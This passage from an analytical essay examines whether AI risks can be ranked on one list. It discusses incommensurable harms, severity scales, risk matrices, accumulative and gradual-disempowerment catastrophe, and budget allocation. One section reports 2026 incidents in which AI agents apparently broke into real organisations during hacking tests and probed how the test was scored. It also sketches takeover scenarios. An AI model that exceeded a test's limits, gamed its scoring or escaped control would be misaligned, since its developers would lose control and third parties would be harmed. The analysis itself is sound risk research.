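Some comparisons give the same result whichever of these numbers the analyst uses. If the Belief in one harm is higher than the Plausibility of another, the first is more likely however the analyst treats ignorance. AI-enabled fraud next year has a Belief close to 1, so it is more likely than any catastrophe that there is substantial evidence against. Where the ranges between Belief and Plausibility overlap, as they do for the pathogen and loss of control, the evidence doesn't determine which is more likely. An analyst who ranks one above the other has to say which number the ranking is based on.

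## Whether deaths, rights and lost privacy can be measured on one severity scale

Suppose a health minister knows for certain that next year hackers will use AI to publish the psychiatric records of 2 million people, and that a faulty AI dosing tool will kill three patients. She can afford to prevent only one. Even with perfect forecasts, she still has to judge which is worse. According to premise 4 of the argument for a single list, the severity of every type of harm can be measured on one scale, which implies that her question has an answer.

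Under the severity table that the MIT panel used, she should stop the breach, because three deaths are on level 3 (substantial) and a breach affecting more than 1 million people is on level 4 (severe). If the hackers had obtained only 900,000 patients' records, both harms would be on level 3. Many people would find it hard to say which harm is worse, and few would expect the answer to depend on whether the number of patients passed a million.

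### No common unit and no comparison

Two harms are incommensurable if no cardinal unit can measure both. They are incomparable if neither is worse, they are not equally bad, and no other relation ranks them. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping these ideas separate, although others, including Joseph Raz, have used the words interchangeably.

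Two values can be compared even if they have no common unit. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives the example of justice and mercy, which plausibly have no common unit. A policy of proportional punishment still does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy in not writing a parking ticket. Similarly, someone can be sure that a massacre is worse than a leaked email address without being able to say how many times worse.

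Ranking by expected harm requires a common unit of harm. Without one, Chang says, cost-benefit analysis and expected utility theory are at best crude heuristics. People could still order the harms by severity. Incomparability is a more serious problem because it means that some pairs of harms have no order at all.

Any comparison also has to be in some respect. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball in length and smaller in mass, but it can't simply be greater. To rank the two harms by severity, the minister would have to choose a measure, because the deaths would come first by years of healthy life lost and the breach would come first by how many people lost control of private information.

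Chang doubts that values have a ranking in the abstract, which counts against the claim that life matters more than privacy in every respect. An emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day makes no mistake if she works 16 and sometimes spends the evening on a good meal. Life outranks food in most choices, but what matters in a choice depends on its purpose. A severity scale for all AI risks has to serve many purposes, from compensating patients to protecting elections, so two experts could give the same harm different scores without disagreeing about any fact.

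### A slightly smaller breach

The small-improvement argument is the best-known argument that some pairs of options have no ordinary ranking. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Raz's version, in which a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

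The same argument works for harms. X is the breach that exposes 2 million records, X− is a breach that exposes 1,998,000, and Y is the three deaths.

1. Neither X nor Y is worse than the other.
2. X− is less bad than X.
3. X− is not less bad than Y.
4. Therefore X and Y are not equally bad, because anything less bad than X would then also be less bad than Y.

If two frauds each seem to have cost $5 million and one turns out to have cost $1,000 less, that one is clearly the smaller loss. Sparing 2,000 patients from the breach would also be a real improvement, but a minister who couldn't choose between the breach and the deaths would probably still be unable to choose.

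The argument depends on the first and third premises, and critics have challenged both. The minister may not know enough. If she learned how many of the patients would lose their jobs, be blackmailed or kill themselves, she might find that the breach had been worse all along. This is plausible for many breaches, because their damage can take years to appear. It is less plausible that more facts would settle every case, since people who agree on all the consequences can still be unsure how to weigh humiliation against death.

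Another objection is that "worse" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way. It would then be neither true nor false that the breach is worse than the deaths, but the argument needs this to be false.

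In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and one can imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that if one sculptor in the line is comparable with Mozart, the next can't be incomparable with him just because he is slightly better, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

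A similar chain could start with one leaked email address, which is clearly less bad than three deaths, and end with 2 million leaked psychiatric records. People disagree about whether such a chain proves anything. It resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, although removing every grain does.

If the minister merely lacks information, a single severity scale could be correct, and research could help to fill it in. On the other explanations, giving each harm a single number misrepresents how the two compare, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another. Scoring the breach 4 and the deaths 3, for example, would rank the breach as more severe when no such ranking exists.

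### Averaging the levels

Even if every harm could be clearly ranked, an average would also depend on the distances between severity levels, which the MIT panel's mean severity treats as equal. The two risks below, with invented figures, show how much those distances matter.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at that level | 10 | 10,000 | 2 million | | |
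| Risk A | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.4 | 400,008 |
| Risk B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | 5,005 |

Risk B ranks first by mean level, but Risk A has about 80 times as many expected deaths. Both calculations use the same probabilities.

One way to see why is to start with Risk B and turn it into Risk A. This moves 30 percentage points of probability down from level 4 to level 3, and 20 points up from level 4 to level 5. Risk A is therefore worse if

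0.2 × (step from level 4 to 5) > 0.3 × (step from level 3 to 4)

or, in other words, if the upper step is more than one and a half times as large as the lower one. Evenly spaced levels make the two steps equal, so Risk B comes first. In deaths, the upper step is about 200 times as large as the lower one.

The definitions of the levels don't determine which order is right. Level 4 covers anything up to 1 million deaths, so it includes a disaster that kills 900,000 people. If we assume 900,000 deaths instead of 10,000, Risk B has about 450,000 expected deaths and ranks first again.

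Most steps up the levels for money multiply the loss by 100, so averaging the levels is closer to averaging the number of zeros in a loss than to averaging the loss itself. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion has a mean level of 4. An even chance of losing $10 million or $1 trillion also has a mean level of 4, although the expected loss is about $500 billion.

Even spacing is hard to accept if each life counts equally, because it implies that going from 10 deaths to 10,000 makes an outcome worse by the same amount as going from 10,000 to 2 million. Someone could defend it by saying that severity is not the same as deaths or dollars, but they would still have to accept that implication.

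### Cox's objections to risk matrices

Many organisations have met these problems in a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, an error that *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls risk inversion.

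Inversion is most likely when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. AI risks roughly fit this pattern if one compares everyday fraud with a pandemic. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out Cox's proof, which uses a matrix with two categories on each side and hazards whose frequency and severity always add up to the same total. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the total is 0.75.

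| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Less common but worse | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |

The lower-rated hazard is more than twice as large. With these numbers, no hazard rated medium is larger than any hazard rated low, so following the matrix would be worse than choosing at random.

Vatanpour and colleagues then tested whether the problem occurred with 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severe infections were indeed rarer, but the matrix didn't rate any smaller risk above a larger one. It did so only after the researchers added hypothetical infections from a curve fitted to the data. They did confirm that the ratings were coarse, since the risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that organisations should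 keep using matrices to start discussions but not to make decisions.

Their data also show that a ranking can depend on judgements of severity even when the frequencies are known. The researchers judged the severity of HIV to be 100,000 and that of a common virus called TT to be 10. HIV was in one donation per million and TT in 30%, so HIV's risk came to 0.1 and TT's to 3, which ranked the milder virus higher. If the researchers had given HIV a severity of 10 million, its risk would have been 10 and it would have ranked first.

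The weights given to likelihood and severity can also decide which risk ranks first. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, then weights them by 0.4 and 0.6. A highly likely catastrophe scores 4.0 and an almost certain serious loss scores 3.8. If the weights were swapped, the catastrophe would still score 4.0, but the serious loss would score 4.2 and rank first. Wall complains that nobody explains the weighting. He thinks a risk score means nothing unless it reflects how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome.

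The MIT panel avoided some of these problems because its experts gave probabilities instead of choosing likelihood categories, but the objections to severity categories still apply to its table.

### What the severity table treats as equal

MIT FutureTech's table has columns for both deaths and money, so although it doesn't set a price on a life, a reader can work out the price that would make the boundaries between levels match in the two columns.

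| Edge of a level | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of level 3 | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of level 5 | Just over 1 million | $100 billion | About $100,000 |

The price put on a death falls by 99% between the top of level 3 and the top of level 4, then rises tenfold. The researchers surely didn't mean to set these prices, and there is no obvious reason why a death should matter less when more people die.

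The levels match privacy breaches with deaths no better. A breach affecting 2 million people is at level 4, and so are 200 deaths and 900,000 deaths. If harms at the same level were equally bad, 200 deaths would be as bad as 900,000. Harms at the same level could instead be only roughly as bad as each other. The breach could then be roughly as bad as 200 deaths and also roughly as bad as 900,000, even though 900,000 deaths are clearly worse than 200. This is possible because rough equality doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. It is a sensible way to read the levels, but it gives no reason to average them.

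The table can also rank risks in the opposite order from their expected deaths, because level 5 covers everything from just over 1 million deaths to extinction. Suppose that one risk has a 2% chance of killing 2 million people, and another has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The first is twice as likely to reach level 5, but the second has 80 million expected deaths compared with 40,000 for the first, even without counting future generations.

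Saeri and colleagues have their own doubts about the levels, but say they needed a common rubric to get estimates for such different harms and used the best one they could find. That is a fair defence of the survey, since without one each expert would have made up their own. Even with a common rubric, though, the scores may not measure the same thing.

### Who bears the harm

An accurate total can leave out something that matters. Suppose one hiring tool's random errors cost 5,000 applicants $1,000 each, while a biased tool costs 100 women $50,000 each. Both tools do $5 million of damage, but the biased one ruins some women's finances and does so because of their sex.

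The philosopher John Rawls objected to adding up gains and losses across people because one person's benefit cannot compensate for another person's hardship. Chang links this idea, which Rawls called the separateness of persons, to the view that some losses have no substitute. If a city's residents each gained $10 from faster hiring, their combined gains could exceed what the 100 women had lost, but the women would be no better off.

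Economists can adjust a total with distributional weights, which make a loss count for more when it falls on someone poorer. If the weights are inversely proportional to income, $1,000 lost by a person who earns $20,000 a year counts as much as $10,000 lost by a person who earns $200,000. The weights account for poverty, but someone has to choose them, and they don't reflect why a person lost the money. A well-paid woman suffers the same wrong as a badly paid one when an employer rejects her because of her sex.

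The MIT table's column for unequal treatment doesn't solve this, because experts were supposed to rate each risk by its worst type of harm. If the biased tool cost women $200 million, the financial loss would put it on level 4. Widespread discrimination is only level 3, so the rating would be the same if the losses had fallen on people at random.

A severity score also doesn't show whether the people harmed could have prevented the harm. The MIT panel rated vulnerability and responsibility separately, and Saeri and colleagues describe the gap between the two as moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm don't suffer most of it. Two risks with the same severity score could therefore need different policies, depending on whether the companies that cause the damage also bear it.

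### Life-years and the price of small risks

Defenders of a common scale can reply that governments weigh unlike goods against each other every day, and that people would die if they refused to. One example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* measures severity in "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", which counts a certain number of injuries as one death.

Health economists use a finer measure, the disability-adjusted life year. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or injury, with each of those years multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Dying 40 years early counts as a loss of 40 years, and living for 20 years with a condition whose weight is 0.3 counts as a loss of 6. A hospital could use this to compare a dosing tool that kills a few patients with one that leaves many in pain.

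Safety regulators often need to compare lives with money, and they use the value of a statistical life to do it. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure applies to small reductions in risk and doesn't imply that any particular person would agree to die for that sum.

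Philosophers who think life has a special status reject even this price as a measure of what a life is worth. Chang notes that if values have no common unit, a government can't accurately measure the lives a workplace rule would save against the cost of the safety equipment. She also finds a possible compromise in Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value but suggested that an agreed currency might do so well enough for practical purposes. That seems right for deaths, injuries and property damage. A regulator can use the figures to see that one rule costs $1 million for each life it saves and another costs $1 billion.

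These measures are much less useful for privacy and rights. To count surveillance in life-years, an analyst would need a weight for living under it. With an invented weight of 0.05, ten years of surveillance for 10 million people would count as 5 million lost life-years, the same as 125,000 deaths that each came 40 years early. With a weight of 0.01, it would equal 25,000 such deaths. The measure gives no basis for choosing the weight, because it was designed for health. If the police jail a healthy woman for criticising the government, it records no loss unless prison makes her ill.

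How much people would pay to keep their data private can measure the severity of some privacy losses, such as the cost of replacing a stolen bank card. But people's answers depend on how much money they have and how well they understand the danger. Others also owe a person her rights whether or not she can pay for them. Prices are an even poorer guide to the value of democratic institutions, because the $50 someone might accept for her vote reflects little of what honest elections are worth to everyone else who has to live under the result.

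### Choices and rates of exchange

Another reply is that people have to trade one harm against another, whatever they say about common units. Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* gives the examples of Ford comparing designs for its Pinto car when one would save $100 million, and a government deciding whether it has spent enough on rescuing sailors from a sunken submarine. If the health minister stops the breach, she has in effect judged that 2 million records matter at least as much as three lives.

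But one choice shows at most a limit on the rate at which the minister would trade records for lives. Her decision is consistent with a rate of 600,000, 60,000 or 600 records per life. It might not show any rate if she stopped the breach because the law required her to protect the records. And if she thought neither harm was worse, she could have chosen which one to prevent without believing they were equal.

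A fixed rate prevents some bad sequences of choices. Suppose the minister thinks that protecting 2 million records is neither better nor worse than preventing three deaths. She starts with the records, switches to preventing the deaths, and later switches to a programme that protects only 1.9 million records. Each switch seemed permissible, but she ends up with a worse version of her first option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome answers that choosing the second option over the first also commits her to choosing it over anything worse than the first, unless she repudiates her earlier choice. A ministry that keeps to its decisions, or explains why it has changed its mind, can therefore avoid the problem without a fixed rate.

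On principle, many people reject a fixed rate for trading rights against other harms. Some think that certain duties always come before benefits. People with more moderate views set a threshold, so that a government may not search everyone's messages to prevent fraud, however much money it would save, but may do so to stop a weapon that would kill millions. They can still compare the options, but they don't think that enough small financial losses will eventually outweigh the right.

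Raz went further and held that being a true companion to someone partly consists in refusing to compare companionship with money. He thought this is why people are indignant when a stranger offers to pay them to leave their spouse for a month. One could say the same of a citizen who refuses to put a price on the right to vote. Chang replies that most people who wouldn't sell a friendship would gladly give up money to keep one, which suggests that they rank friendship higher. The same is probably true of the vote, so outrage at selling it is weak evidence that it can't be compared with money.

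Someone still has to set the rates or thresholds a government uses. In Wall's account, the engineers Stan Kaplan and John Garrick left this to the public, through the democratic process. That works for the cost of a breach or a safety rule, since voters can change a rate they come to regret. It doesn't work in the same way for the risk of an authoritarian takeover, because a successful takeover would leave people with no means of changing the rate.

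### Where a rough scale works

The most modest defence of a common scale is that it can separate extreme cases. Chang accepts that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, a very good instance of one can plausibly be compared with a very poor instance of the other. Achieving a lifelong goal adds more to a life than a lukewarm cup of coffee, however happiness and the pleasures of taste compare in general. For the same reason, a permanent dictatorship is worse than a $5,000 fraud, and 1,000 deaths are worse than the leak of one email address.

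eight2late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) lists a condition that Cox set for risk matrices, which is that every risk in the highest category must be larger than every risk in the lowest. The MIT table would probably meet a version of this condition for severity. Everything on level 5 is a disaster for a country or the whole world, and nearly everything on level 1 is a nuisance. This holds for rights and democratic institutions as well as for deaths, and it requires no unit.

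The scale is least reliable in the middle, where most of the disputed comparisons are. It puts an authoritarian takeover on the same level as a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and neither the table nor the replies above show which is worse. Premise 4 is therefore true enough to sort outcomes into a few broad groups, and to compare deaths, injuries and money in more detail. It doesn't support an exact ranking of 24 risks that threaten lives, rights and elections in different proportions.

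## Whether present harms and future catastrophes are separate risks

Even if a health minister could express every AI harm in deaths, she would still have to decide where one risk ends and the next begins. Premise 5 of the argument for a single list is that the risks are separate enough to rank one by one. They may not be, because disinformation might weaken a country's response to a pandemic, and a race between developers might make loss of control more likely. If present harms raise the odds of later catastrophes, a harm's place on the list depends on how much of the later damage the minister attributes to it.

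### Sudden and accumulative catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could end human history. In the first, which she calls decisive, a very capable system causes extinction or permanent decline in one abrupt event. Her example is a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more paperclips, and eliminates people because they might switch it off.

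In what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative existential risk, smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken the economy, politics and public trust over the years, until a shock causes a collapse from which nobody can recover. No single system is powerful enough to cause the collapse alone. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to serious harm. She thinks most writers on existential risk have considered only decisive events, and have therefore treated fraud, surveillance and job losses as a separate and lesser problem.

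Her main example, the "perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. The name comes from the initials of five groups of harms, all of which exist in milder forms today:

- Manipulation: AI assistants feed people personalised propaganda, and fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals hijack household devices, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell genuine messages from fakes.
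- Surveillance and erosion of trust: democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- Rights infringement: AI systems single people out for unfair scrutiny, often with no accountability.

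Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Faults in the AI systems behind hospitals and communications get worse under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the collapse may become irreversible.

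The scenario shows how the harms could combine, but it is less clear how much the accumulated harms contribute to the collapse. In Kasirzadeh's general account, a modest shock can start the collapse, but the shock in this scenario blacks out three continents and would be a disaster for any society. Blaming the collapse on years of disinformation and surveillance would require a reason to think that a society without them would have recovered.

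Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but not that it is permanent, since most economies recovered. Her argument is therefore stronger for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and she allows for reading it as a claim about catastrophic risk.

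### Risk factors and gradual disempowerment

Ord offers a way to connect the two kinds of harm without predicting a particular collapse. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it could not cause one itself. His standard example is a war between great powers. Ord thinks removing the chance of such a war this century might cut all existential risk by a tenth. On his estimate of one in six, that would be more than a percentage point, far more than all natural risks combined. *Existential risk factor*, a reference page from the Effective Altruism Forum, calls something that lowers existential risk a security factor.

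*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies Ord's idea of a risk factor to AI systems that exist or that developers are close to building. In one of the paper's pathways, social media algorithms promote misinformation, which makes people less willing to wear masks or accept vaccines in a pandemic. In another, rivalry over AI raises tension between nuclear powers and tempts developers to neglect safety. In a third, AI surveillance leads to a repressive regime that nobody can remove.

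They also suggest giving more attention to tension between states than to surveillance, because tension affects five of their six sources of existential risk and surveillance affects only one. They call any such conclusion "speculative at best", and rightly, because one strong link from surveillance to permanent dictatorship could matter more than five weak links from tension.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential catastrophe that needs neither a sudden shock nor an AI system that plots to take power. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, partly because of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Businesses need workers, who use their wages to buy things. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US economic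 output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

If AI did most of this work, institutions would have much less reason to serve people, even if every system followed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to give their citizens less say. At first people might stay rich while losing influence over how the economy and the government worked. Later they might be unable to afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses could outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar path from job losses to people being unable to meet their basic needs.

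Solving a problem in one part of society can make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The payments replace lost wages, but they also leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. On this account, a job that AI replaces this year is a present harm and might also be a small step towards loss of control. A taxonomy with separate headings for employment and loss of control could list it under both.

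### Counting the same deaths twice

Suppose AI-generated medical misinformation kills 1,000 people by persuading them to refuse treatment. It also destroys trust in health authorities, which raises the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people from 2% to 3%. With these invented figures, the additional expected deaths are

(0.03 − 0.02) × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

The misinformation is a minor risk if an analyst counts only the 1,000 expected deaths it causes directly. Counting its total effect raises the figure to 1,001,000. But the extra million deaths would all happen in the pandemic, so an analyst who also lists the pandemic at its full 3% counts them twice.

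| Expected deaths | Misinformation | Pandemic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm only | 1,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,001,000 |
| Total effect of misinformation, and the full pandemic | 1,001,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,001,000 |
| Extra pandemic deaths moved to misinformation | 1,001,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,001,000 |

The first and last rows both have the right sum, but their figures for the misinformation risk differ by a factor of a thousand. Which row to use depends on the decision. A hospital planner needs to know that the chance of the pandemic is 3%, whatever the reason, while an official deciding whether to act on misinformation needs to know its total effect.

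Reassigning expected deaths from one entry to another stops working when two factors reinforce each other. Suppose the chance of the pandemic is 2% normally, 3% with either misinformation or a breakdown in international cooperation alone, and 6% with both. If both are present, removing either one lowers the chance by 3 points and prevents 3 million expected deaths. Removing both prevents 4 million, not 6 million. There is no single correct way to divide the 4 million between them.

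Ord took his idea partly from researchers who measure the global burden of disease. They sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, and separately estimate how many deaths would not have happened if nobody smoked. They don't add the smoking deaths to the cancer deaths, because many are the same deaths. An analyst could do the same for AI, with one list of catastrophes and another of the factors behind them. Premise 5 fails for a list that mixes the two. The MIT panel's list does this by ranking races between developers alongside the weapons and dangerous systems that those races may produce.

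### Doubts about the links

The million deaths in the example depend entirely on the assumed rise from 2% to 3%, but the misinformation would have to raise the chance of the pandemic by only 0.001 percentage points to match the 1,000 direct deaths. No forecaster could detect a change that small, given that the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by more than 2.5 percentage points on the chance of extinction from AI. Leaving the link out amounts to guessing that it is zero. Someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance that the link exists should still expect it to add 100,000 deaths.

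Sometimes even the direction of the effect is unclear. Ord lists global economic stagnation as a likely risk factor, but a stagnant economy might also develop dangerous technologies more slowly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so their pathways don't show whether AI raises or lowers that risk overall.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. In his view, their societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The objection is only partly fair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit et al. explain why they expect resistance to fail, for example because firms that keep people in charge would lose business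 to firms that don't. But neither paper shows that resistance would usually fail.

Opposition to AI might not make the world safer. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from the expectation of very powerful AI as well as from the technology itself. Similarly, a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Opposition could then be a security factor if it led to better laws, and a risk factor if it led to violent conflict.

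A broader worry is that almost any harm could count as a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count the carbon emissions from training AI models as one, and cite an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for one language model, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions. Training a model does raise climate risk, but so does running a busy airport, and a term that covers both is little help in deciding what deserves attention. One can reply that the technology industry as a whole produces about 3% of greenhouse gas emissions, which is not trivial. The size of a risk factor therefore depends on how much is included in it, just as the size of a risk depends on how finely a taxonomy divides it.

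Linking present harms to catastrophes may also restore the priority of existential risk that many people who work on present harms reject. If the catastrophe in the example were extinction, and the analyst counted Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-trillion rise in its probability would outweigh the 1,000 direct deaths. Hiring bias would then be ranked mainly by somebody's guess about its effect on human survival, and a biased tool with no such effect would rank very low. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study how social harms compound as carefully as they study superintelligence. That would direct more attention to some present harms, but because they might contribute to a catastrophe, which might seem irrelevant to the woman whom the hiring tool rejected.

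### What would establish a link

A researcher could test the link from misinformation to a deadly pandemic in parts. A social media company could show users in randomly chosen regions less medical misinformation, and the researcher could compare vaccination rates between those regions and the rest. She could then compare how places with similar hospitals but different levels of trust fared in the same outbreak. The evidence for the link would be stronger if deaths rose steadily as trust fell, and stronger still if a programme that restored trust reduced deaths.

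It would be much harder to show that findings from ordinary outbreaks apply to one that kills 100 million people. Kasirzadeh expects thresholds beyond which a small disturbance causes an abrupt change. If she is right, observations from below a threshold could be badly misleading about what happens above it. She proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early warning signs, but leaves open how to identify the thresholds. Simulations would help people work out what follows if certain links exist, but people would still need evidence that those links exist.

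Gradual disempowerment is easier to track, because some of its early steps would appear in economic statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. The first step of their argument would gain support if labour's share of US output fell far below 60% as AI spread, but the evidence would count against it if that share stayed near 60% even after AI could do most office work.

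The next step is that governments neglect people they no longer need. Researchers could check whether governments become less responsive to voters as they rely less on taxing wages. Oil states are suggestive but imperfect evidence, because they still need human soldiers and officials, and a government that needed neither might behave differently.

### When a speculative hazard causes harm

A speculative risk can also become a documented one. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured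 tests.

An AI agent breaking into a real company during a test is now a harm with identifiable victims, but a few years earlier most people would have called it a speculative hazard. Permanent loss of control is still speculative, although some accounts of how it might begin include an agent acting outside the limits its developer set.

The incidents show that agents can do damage outside a test that was believed to be contained, and that a developer may not notice at once. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about a week after the attack ended. But OpenAI then moved to contain them, and loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking lasting power. Anthropic's incidents may be better evidence of careless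 test design than of what its models are inclined to do.

Someone who thought the chance of losing control of AI was close to zero should probably raise that estimate, but the incidents alone don't show by how much. That depends on how many similar tests ended without a breach and how often such a breach would lead to something people couldn't stop.

Anyone adding these events to a ranked list would also have to decide where to put them, because they were cyberattacks on real companies and are also evidence about loss of control. Price notes that short-term and long-term risks are connected at least through governance, because regulators have to deal with both. A rule requiring developers to isolate such tests properly and report every breach would help protect the next company from a break-in and give earlier warning of agents that were becoming harder to stop.

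## Setting priorities without a single ranking

A government does not have to decide whether break-ins or loss of control is the bigger risk before it requires AI developers to isolate risky tests and report every breach. But premise 2 of the argument for a single list is that any division of money, staff and attention amounts to a ranking. On that view, a government that pays for this rule instead of something else has ranked the risks, whether or not it admits it.

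### Ordering, selecting and allocating

*Getting Our Priorities Straight* (Driesen, 2001), a paper on US pollution law, distinguishes three meanings of "setting priorities". Ordering means doing tasks one after another, selection means doing some and leaving others undone, and allocation means giving one task more time or money than another.

Driesen argues that only some allocations set priorities. A lawyer may spend longer on an antitrust case than on a simple divorce because antitrust trials take more preparation, even though she is equally committed to both clients. The same could be true of the foundation that spent nine times as much on loss of control as on hiring bias, if the first kind of research needs expensive computers and the second needs only a few auditors.

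Outsiders can't infer an agency's priorities from its results either. Driesen gives the example of a law student who spends plenty of time on a class but fails because she can't understand the material. Similarly, an agency with a poor record on AI-enabled fraud might have made fraud its top priority and then lost in court.

Premise 2 is therefore false as stated, but it is closer to true when an agency is choosing which tasks to fund. An agency that leaves a task undone for lack of money has usually judged that the money does more good elsewhere. But that is a judgement about tasks, and the best task is not always the one that addresses the biggest risk.

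### The biggest risk and the best measure

Suppose a regulator has $10 million and is considering three risks. AI-assisted pathogens account for 1,000 expected deaths a year, faulty medical software for 600, and AI-enabled attacks on power grids for 500. Each measure below would cost the full $10 million. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Effect | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
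| Screen orders for genetic material | Cuts the pathogen risk by 10% | 100 |
| Test medical software before sale | Cuts the software risk by 20% | 120 |
| Make developers report serious faults and break-ins | Cuts all three risks by 7% | 147 |

Screening is the best measure against pathogens, and testing the best against faulty software. The reporting rule comes first overall only because it reduces three risks at once. A regulator who started with the biggest risk and then looked for the best way to reduce it would choose screening, which saves 47 fewer lives than the reporting rule.

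A defender of ranking can point out that this calculation still ranks the measures, and that it needs probabilities and a common unit, in this case deaths. But the decision here depends on how the measures rank, and choosing by the size of the risks would select the wrong one. The US National Academies separate risk analysis, which estimates how likely harms are and how large they would be, from risk management, which weighs the alternatives and selects an action, taking engineering, cost and politics into account.

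A ranked list of measures can also mislead. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compares two common pieces of advice: to choose the set of measures that does the most good together, and to rank the measures and work down the list until the money runs out. He finds that the two conflict when the measures' effects are uncertain but correlated, as they often are in practice.

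For example, suppose a government can afford two of three ways of catching people who use AI to make a pathogen. The first monitors conversations with chatbots and catches 60% of them. The second is a similar monitor that catches 55%, all of whom the first would have caught anyway. The third screens orders for genetic material and catches 40%, independently of the other two. Working down the list, the government would buy both monitors and catch 60%. With one monitor and the screening, it would catch

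1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76, or 76%

### How the EPA ranked 31 problems

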